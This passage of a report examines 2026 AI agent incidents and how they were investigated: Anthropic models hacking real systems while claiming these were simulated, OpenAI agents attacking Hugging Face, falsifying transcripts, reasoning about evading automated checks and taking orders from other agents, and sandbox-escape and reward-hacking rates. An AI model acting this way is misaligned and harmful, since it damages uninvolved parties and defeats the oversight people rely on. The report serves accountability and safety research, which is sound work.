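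A rate of 5.5% over ten actions is not enough to estimate how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely linked, so that after finding a reason to ignore one warning it would find a reason to ignore the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

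The research model's conduct also did not match the principles it described. Researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but carried on in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. This is consistent if the model sincerely thought the target was simulated. Its behavior was more worrying when Anthropic replayed the debate with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model attacked none of the real systems, but in every rerun it began searching for another target that might be simulated. It was still trying to finish the task and could eventually have misjudged another real system.

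### The two Opus models

Claude Opus 4.7 usually accepted that the company it was attacking was real, so believing it was in a simulation does not generally explain what it did. The edited reruns showed that its actions depended on permission instead. According to Anthropic, a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns with more serious actions (changing data, trying to get around a login or scanning the system) from about 21% to 2%. The share in which the model only read pages or data fell from about 48% to 21%.

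This looks like an honest mistake about permission, but the model made almost no effort to check. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. In one exchange, it initially gave a 95% probability that it was authorised, saying that it was taking part in an exercise with a set target.

Researchers also asked the model to divide the probability between three possibilities for what the system was. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had agreed to take part, 27% to a target built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. By its own estimate, the model had a one in four chance of breaking into an uninvolved company's system, which is reckless even if it was wrong in good faith about everything else. However, it produced the estimate only when asked, and there is no sign that it had weighed the odds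 during the attack.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a more consistent account. None of its reasoning described the internet as simulated, and 87% of it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked what those systems were, the model never judged an uninvolved third party to be the most likely owner, and it always said it was authorised. This consistency fits an honest mistake, but it also fits an assumption the model never examined. Anthropic found this incident last and has not rerun it with edits, so nobody has tested whether the model's actions depended on what it said.

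### Mistake, bias or insincerity

An investigator who hears "I thought it was simulated" has at least four explanations to consider, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected results | Best fit among these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Correcting the belief changes the action; copies with the same information make the same mistake | Opus 4.7 on permission, in part |
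| Biased reasoning | Copies without the agent's history read the evidence better; the agent's errors favour carrying on | Mythos 5 and the internal research model |
| Recklessness | The agent carries on even when it admits that it may do harm | Mythos 5, and Opus 4.7 to a lesser degree |
| Insincerity | The agent internally represents the target as real while writing that it is simulated | Possibly Mythos 5, on weak evidence |

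More than one explanation can apply to the same agent, as biased reasoning and recklessness both do to Mythos 5.

Insincerity is much harder to establish than the others, because an investigator has to show that the model believed one thing while saying another. Tests of words and actions can't show this on their own. Mythos 5's actions stayed the same when its statements changed. This could happen if it secretly knew the truth, but also if it had no settled view and the question didn't affect its choice. Its answers varied with the expected reader, which could mean that it was hiding something or responding to the tone of the question.

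Of the four methods, only interpretability could reveal a belief separately from what the model wrote and did. The template lens found activations associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The NLA gave a stronger hint. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions in which the agent had explicitly referred to a simulation, and in 44 of them (19%) the NLA described something as real even though the nearby text did not. For instance, while the agent wrote that it was filling in a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real payment page that had just loaded.

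This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because the page was real, and a model may represent the features that make a page look genuine without concluding that it is genuine. To interpret the 19%, investigators would also need to know how often the NLA describes things as real when a model is working in a simulation.

Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were constructing excuses. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing out such a justification, so the NLA may have been describing only the text. For the internal research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of the 210 responses in which it said it would not attack a real target and then carried on, and in none of the responses in which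 it accepted that the target was real and stopped. That contrast is informative only if the second group was large enough, because at a rate of about 5%, finding none would not be surprising among fewer than about 60 responses.

Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If a model gives one answer when it reads a result in isolation, another during a long task and a third under questioning, it may have no single belief for its statements to misrepresent. Investigators can reach a useful finding without settling this question. For Mythos 5, they could report that the agent repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, that this was a poor reading of the evidence, and that the agent's actions did not change when the evidence for a simulation weakened. They can test each of these claims without accusing the agent of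 lying.

### How much weight the tests can bear

A rerun differs from the accident because the model starts from a transcript in which it has already begun a harmful course of action. Mythos 5's response to the scope reminders shows how strongly that can influence what it does next. Reruns are therefore probably better evidence of why an agent carried on than of why it began. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the whole task from the start, but the agent may then correctly suspect that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because models have also claimed to be in a simulation when they were doing real harm.

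Most of the percentages also depend on AI models that Anthropic used to classify the text. Researchers read samples of the results but could not check them all. The percentages also depend on what each experiment counted and how many turns it ran. In one experiment from action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns, while in another from the same action it went ahead in about 77%. Neither figure is the true rate at which Mythos 5 would have misbehaved. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a classifier that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so in both. The finding that evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did rests on such a comparison, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

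The choice of question can also change how well a model's words appear to match its actions. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether the attack would harm real people, most said yes but often attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between words and actions. An investigator who asked the first question would have reported a much more widespread problem than one who asked the second.

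Despite the July mistake, Anthropic still trusts the models' reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience with that reasoning and those answers. That experience is a fair reason to read the transcript first, but a weaker reason to prefer the model's words when the methods disagree, because it includes many cases in which those words were wrong. The July account was wrong about whether a belief explained an action. Resampling tests this more directly, because investigators change the belief and observe the action.

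Most of this evidence comes from the company that trained the models. METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents independently but did not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check how the company classified the agent's reasoning. They would also need access to the model to repeat the reruns.

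## Who investigates, and with what access

When an aircraft crashes, investigators can take evidence from the airline and the manufacturer whether or not the companies agree. Outsiders who investigate an AI agent have so far needed the developer's permission to read the transcripts, run the model or publish what they found.

### Independence in transport investigations

ICAO's *Annex 13* requires a country's investigation body to be independent and to have unrestricted authority over how it investigates. In the United States, Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, which left the board free to criticise the department's regulators. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter an accident site and inspect a company's records. It takes custody of the wreckage and decides who tests it and how.

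The NTSB still relies on companies for expertise, because few people outside a manufacturer know its aircraft in detail. Under its party system, it invites organisations connected to the accident to contribute specialists, who help gather facts under an NTSB investigator's direction. These parties may propose findings, but they cannot send lawyers or take part in the board's analysis, and they need permission to release information. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing details of the crash without permission, but the company still had to supply evidence.

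Parties may have to pay damages after an accident, which gives them a conflict of interest. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the NTSB, warned about this and recommended that the board use outside experts more. The board at least controls what it publishes. A company can ask it to withhold trade secrets, but the board decides and can release them if safety requires it.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

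After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR study how its agents had behaved. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

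METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did instances collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies.

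OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more when they asked for broader evidence. On the second visit, they tested how complete this set was by trying to trace a random sample of messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back to study about 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search, including some they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them.

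The investigators also made one of their main findings on the third visit, when they discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, but it could have ended it after two days, and the public might never have learned how far the tampering went.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
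| Who opens the investigation | The NTSB | OpenAI, by allowing access |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | METR and OpenAI together; OpenAI set the dates |
| How investigators get evidence | Custody and subpoena | Requests, which OpenAI could refuse |
| Who controls the tests | The NTSB | OpenAI; nobody could run the main model |
| Who decides what to publish | The NTSB | METR, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

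The lack of custody limited what the investigators could check. METR's report describes an agent that agreed to risk its own task in an experiment for the group. The investigators added this case after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer consult the transcript to see whether the agent had followed through.

### The dispute over the inquiry's independence

Critics object that the inquiry depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every stage. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Other critics argue that a company that can redact a report and refuse the next request for access should not call the result independent.

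Freedman, the head of the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, argue that no independent institution would have discovered the year's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet about them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Their argument is stronger for Anthropic's incidents, some of whose victims had noticed nothing, than for the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face noticed itself and reported to the FBI.

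METR replies that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, even on limited terms, and that the inquiry sets an excellent precedent. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made nine researchers available for questions and repeatedly raised the limits on how much analysis the investigators could run. METR's report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included the same kind of statement.

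The published report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the power to redact does not seem to have suppressed the main findings about the agents. The limits on scope weakened the report more, because they excluded OpenAI's own conduct. An NTSB investigator would have routinely examined that conduct, as the board examined Uber's staffing and supervision after the Tempe collision. METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

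OpenAI also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. Readers can't tell how much this softened the report. The NTSB publishes the submissions it receives from parties, so readers can see what each company wanted it to conclude. METR and OpenAI could likewise publish the edits OpenAI requested, leaving out only the confidential passages.

The inquiry showed that a developer can open its transcripts to outsiders within weeks of an incident without revealing its most valuable secrets, which makes it harder for other companies to justify refusing. But another company could cite the inquiry as proof that investigators need only a few days and a list of agreed questions.

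### Relying on AI analysts

The investigators could not have read the evidence unaided. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and many of the transcripts were several times longer. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years.

METR therefore used instances of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify what they found and write up the most interesting cases. These instances often managed agents of their own, and together they produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but had to accept much of the analysis on trust.

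The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified records missed the agent that had founded the message board, although the investigators knew from other evidence that it had falsified some of its own records. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

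The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, the analyst that wrote up the malicious code change at Hugging Face did not make clear that the agent's harmless-sounding description of it was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR warns that, as a result, its report may be too charitable about the agents' motives and exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

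Deliberate deceit was also possible, because METR was using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which copies of the same model had taken part. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An airline would not be allowed to have only the captain's close friend transcribe the cockpit recording, even if that friend were honest.

Investigators can check AI analysts in several ways:

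- They can test a result against facts the analyst has not seen. METR estimated when each action took place, then hid times it already knew and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, though a few estimates were wrong by hours.
- They can plant known cases. Suppose investigators hide 50 examples of tampering among the transcripts and the analyst finds 40. If the planted examples are as hard to spot as real ones, the analyst misses about a fifth of cases, and the 96 falsified transcripts that METR's search found would suggest a true total of about 120.
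- They can give a second analyst the agents' actions without their reasoning. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the agent's excuses, and an analyst might be less sympathetic for the same reason.
- They can use a model from another developer. A company may not want a rival's model to read its transcripts, but it could run a model with public weights on its own computers.
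- They can require the analyst to link every claim to a passage in a transcript, and have a person read a random sample of those passages as well as the most striking ones.

These checks catch carelessness and bias much better than they catch deceit. A deceptive analyst could behave well on planted cases if it recognised them, and models from different developers may share the same faults. For the findings that matter most, such as whether an agent tried to hide evidence from people, investigators still need to read the original text themselves.

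### Questions for a root-cause inquiry

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what an investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR's questions for investigators concern the misbehaviour itself and its origins.

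| METR's question | Did the OpenAI inquiry cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and under what conditions? | Yes |
| What safeguards were active? | Partly; their effectiveness was out of scope |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop? | Yes |
| Did they deceive people or collude? | Yes |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | No |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? | No |
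| Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly? | No |
| Would the developer's remedies address the causes? | No |

To answer all of these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI classifiers. METR wants some investigations to include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry when the public needs basic facts quickly.

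The OpenAI inquiry shows why investigators need access to training. Agents that reached the message board often carried out assignments from other agents. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had sometimes taught agents to collaborate, which might explain why they treated requests from unfamiliar agents as instructions. METR could report this suggestion but not test it. With access to the training data, investigators could have looked for tasks that rewarded agents for obeying one another, and checked whether a model trained without those tasks still carried out other agents' assignments.

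### Later arrangements

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more time than it had at OpenAI. The investigation covers all four of Anthropic's incidents and lasts eight weeks, though it could be extended. Eight weeks would be enough to repeat Anthropic's reruns and try new ones, if METR can use the models. Anthropic published and revised its own explanation before METR began, which gives METR specific claims to test, but METR might focus too much on the questions Anthropic chose.

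METR also plans to review the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute is a public body that tests models supplied by developers, so the review could raise questions about those developers as well as the institute. A government investigator might be reluctant to criticise another part of the government, a problem Congress addressed when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

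In October 2026 Anthropic announced a standing arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

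Embedded assessors can know a company's systems before anything goes wrong, and may notice an incident the company has missed or would prefer not to disclose. Outside testing has already produced similar results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards had been out of scope in August.

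Anthropic compares the METR staff embedded at the company to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions can't end the arrangement. An embedded assessor who becomes too critical could lose access when the agreement expires. METR raised commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, which gives it some protection, but it still needs a company's permission for access.

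The same few organisations also do much of this work. If METR used a faulty method, the error could affect investigations at two of the largest developers and at a government institute. Several teams with separate funding and different AI analysts would make such errors easier to find.

### A public investigation agency

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal agency modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, the staff and computing resources to examine AI systems, and permission to work with outside experts such as METR. Clear triggers would determine when it could open an investigation, and each investigation would be limited to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face overlapping inquiries.

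No existing body has both the power to compel evidence and the technical expertise to investigate these accidents for safety lessons. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, but they look for violations of the law, not safety lessons. METR has the technical knowledge but can't compel anyone to cooperate. An agency with a safety mandate could compel evidence and leave liability to the courts, as the NTSB does.

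The agency's success would depend largely on which incidents triggered an investigation. METR's earlier risk report documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. If each had needed as much computing as the OpenAI inquiry, analysis alone would have cost about $18 million, though most were much simpler. An agency that waited for deaths or enormous financial losses, however, would have missed every incident of 2026. Transport investigators deal with this by examining serious near misses as well as crashes.

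An unreleased model would also be harder to keep safely than an aircraft wing, because a copy could be valuable to criminals or foreign governments. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An agency could instead seal an exact copy on the developer's computers, so that the developer could not alter or withhold the evidence, and run its own tests there under supervision.

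The idea of stronger outside investigation has reached Congress. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident, similar patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California legislators have pursued a different approach, using independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers' safety practices. These checks might prevent some accidents, but they would not give anyone the power to take evidence after one.

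### Duties to report an incident

An investigation agency can act only on incidents it hears about. The European Union and California already require some developers to report them, and New York soon will.

| Law | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026 | Incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
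| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |

The EU has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply. The EU's duty for general-purpose models is broader than California's in some respects, since it includes serious property damage without injury. It is less clear how that duty applies to an unreleased model that a company uses only for research.

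*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Each loss of control that California alleges against OpenAI would therefore have been reportable on that ground only if it hurt someone.

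The remaining category requires no injury, but it has three conditions. The model must use deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, this must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack on Hugging Face might meet the first two conditions but that the third would be hard to meet. METR later found that agents had falsified transcripts and reasoned about evading OpenAI's automated checks, which strengthens the case for deception. It remains doubtful that the attack met the third condition, since it injured nobody and its financial cost was limited.

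A developer often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because a report is supposed to start the investigation that establishes how serious the incident was. They would require a short notice whenever an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security. The company could provide more detail after dealing with the emergency. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, moves in this direction by dropping the requirement of harm from three of its four categories, including loss of control.

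Even a timely report may give investigators little information. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so officials would still need the power to demand transcripts and other evidence. Some state laws also restrict what agencies can share from companies' assessments of their internal models. The EU AI Act allows confidential sharing with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials could learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

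## Turning findings into changes in training

Safety specialists regard retraining as one of the weaker remedies for human error. *RCA2*, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guide to accident reviews, ranks remedies by how little they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. A tube that physically cannot connect to the wrong machine is a stronger remedy, software alerts and checklists are intermediate, and warnings, new policies and most training are weaker. Retraining one nurse may stop that nurse from repeating an error, but it does nothing about other nurses in the same circumstances. Training the whole staff helps only until people leave or forget.

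These objections are much weaker when the operator is a model. One round of training changes every copy the developer runs afterwards, and the change isn't lost through staff turnover or forgetting, though later training can undo it. But a retrained model still has to choose well in a dangerous situation, while a closed network removes the dangerous option.

The effects of training are also hard to predict, because a change aimed at one habit can alter others. OpenAI trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. It believes this training is why, when the tool was switched off, agents began leaving each other messages in improvised places, such as web addresses on a shared index page.

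### Which remedy fits which finding

| Finding | Remedy | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach systems it never needed | Environment: close the route | Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened on an isolated network |
| The agent needed its access but misused it | Permissions: check risky actions before they run | The action checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions |
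| The agent had no clear limit, or lost sight of it | Instructions: state the limit and repeat it | OpenAI's models attacked out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often, in early tests, with the scaffold and system prompt of its coding product |
| The agent crossed limits it understood, or did so in many settings | Training: reward stopping, and repair tasks that reward cheating | Extra training tasks reduced biased reasoning in a branch of Mythos 5 |
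| The model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has corrected | Release decision: delay, restrict or withdraw it | OpenAI stopped running and training the research model behind the Hugging Face attack |

Most accidents need more than one of these changes. In the case of the lost backup, the company could show the time of the last update on the status page and require approval for deletions. Retraining would be worthwhile if reruns showed that the model often relies on old pages. The company can make the first two changes within days, while a change in training takes effect only when the developer releases another model.

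The same remedy can also work well for one agent and badly for another. According to Anthropic, the action checker would have denied 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being denied, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. A checker may be enough for an agent like Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 also needed different training.

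Other findings concern the company more than the agent. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Unlike a general instruction to be more careful, these criteria define when the work is finished.

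### Anthropic's search for a cause in training

To find the origin of the biased reasoning it had found in the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used an AI classifier to search reinforcement learning episodes for cases where a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint.

| Model | Early in training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
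| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Most of these cases were mild. In 42% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. In another 15.5%, it tried to guess what was in the answer key. If training had consistently rewarded this kind of reasoning, the rates should have risen, but they fell or stayed roughly level.

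Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training episodes for the excuse the model used in the incident, that reckless or dishonest acts are acceptable in a simulation. The excuse appeared in about one in 4,000 episodes, mostly in tasks that involved operating a website or desktop application. Some of these tasks were broken, so the intended solution was unavailable, and the model then invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other users' accounts. In one episode it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, after noting that this might be misuse but that it was in a sandbox anyway.

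The model was right that the websites in these tasks were mock-ups. Within the affected groups of tasks, the rate of such episodes fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 finished with a higher rate, 0.21%, yet behaved much better than Mythos 5 in most later tests. Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause.

The falling rates do not rule out training as a cause, because a model may learn to drop an excuse in familiar tasks and still use it in unfamiliar ones. The rates in training were also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and an AI grader scored their biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate late in training, but in these scenarios Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 was the best.

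An experiment gives stronger evidence that flawed tasks can cause this sort of harm. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 tasks in which they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models Anthropic tested did so. But the researchers chose the training tasks for their flaws, so the experiment cannot show how much the flawed tasks in Mythos 5's normal training contributed.

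### The two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic had a few training tasks designed to teach models to accept limits. It made an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It then trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these tasks and the other without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions.

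Anthropic had doubts about the quality of the tasks, weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. After further experiments, it believes removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. But the first version might not have prevented the incident, since Anthropic says both versions would behave similarly, at slightly different rates.

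In a later experiment, Anthropic started with a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, which had a mean biased-reasoning score of 5.2. Anthropic trained this copy with a broader set of alignment tasks, and its score fell to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same copy, scored 4.1.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. The comparison used only 12 seeds (starting points for the simulated tests) and appears to include one trained model per branch. Feng and colleagues' experiments with small models showed how much a habit can vary between training runs that differ only by chance. The released model was also trained with the penalty for clarifying questions, so the missing tasks may not explain the whole difference. Because the better branch used a broader set of tasks than the first version of Mythos 5, its score doesn't show how that version would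 have done.

The original decision treated a difference too small to measure reliably as if it were no difference. Anthropic had removed tasks that taught the model to stop, which was a reason to expect it to stop less often. It would have been more useful to give both versions many new impossible tasks before release and count how often each stopped.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o in April 2025. In its review the following month, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update within days, and later said it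 would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when test and trial results were good.

### Testing whether a fix works

IHI recommends that every remedy have a named person responsible for it and at least one measure of success. A process measure shows whether someone carried out the remedy, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. Adding alignment tasks to training meets a process measure, but the developer still has to check whether the next model behaves differently to measure the outcome.

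One way to use the findings is to replay the incident with newer models, as in the substitution test. Mythos 5.1 declined to continue in about 85% of replays of the Mythos 5 transcript, 75% of the internal research model's and 82% of Opus 4.7's. Opus 5 was less consistent, declining always with the Mythos 5 transcript, almost never with the research model's and about half the time with Opus 4.7's. At the point where the research model had recognised a real company and backed away, Mythos 5.1 did the same within ten actions in only about 14% of replays, the highest rate of the nine models.

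A replay starts with another model's decisions, so Anthropic also rebuilt the exercise as a simulation that models could work through from the beginning, and that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if, for example, the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. A second set of simulations covered other kinds of computing work that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

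| Model | Severe harm in the rebuilt exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

With 150 runs, the fall from 82% to about a third is far too large to be chance, though the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in the rebuilt exercise than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Newer training seems to have removed much of what was unusual about Mythos 5 without improving on the models before it. The older models may have done less harm partly because they were less capable. The sandbox tests show clearer progress, although Anthropic warns against relying on the models' exact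 ranking.

Less biased reasoning also does not guarantee less harm. Opus 4.6 had a worse biased-reasoning score than Mythos 5 but did severe harm about a quarter as often. Anthropic gives no rate of harmful actions for the branch with more alignment tasks, so it is still uncertain how much those tasks help prevent attacks.

Another difficulty is that the models often recognised the simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had said that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. The people were simulated, and their AI-written messages may have given that away.

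When a model recognises that it is in a simulation, both good and bad results are harder to interpret. It might do harm there but be careful on the real internet, or it might behave well only because it suspects a test. Replays avoid part of this problem because the evidence in the transcript came from real systems. Developers therefore have more reason to trust a fix that works in both simulations and replays.

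### Fitting the fix to one incident

A developer could train a model to behave perfectly in misconfigured hacking exercises but leave it just as reckless elsewhere. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, compares this kind of response to whack-a-mole, because the organisation keeps fixing symptoms and the same accident keeps happening.

The results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are less open to this suspicion. Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them, and their improvement was a side effect of other changes, not the result of training towards this measure. Anthropic has since made the rebuilt scenarios a standard part of its pre-release tests. Future scores on them will be less informative if developers adjust training until models pass.

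Developers can keep some scenarios out of training and away from the people who design the training. They can also test for the same fault in unrelated work. For example, a developer that trains an agent to stop when a practice target disappears could check whether the agent also stops when a supplier's website closes halfway through an order.

### Teaching a model to hide its reasoning

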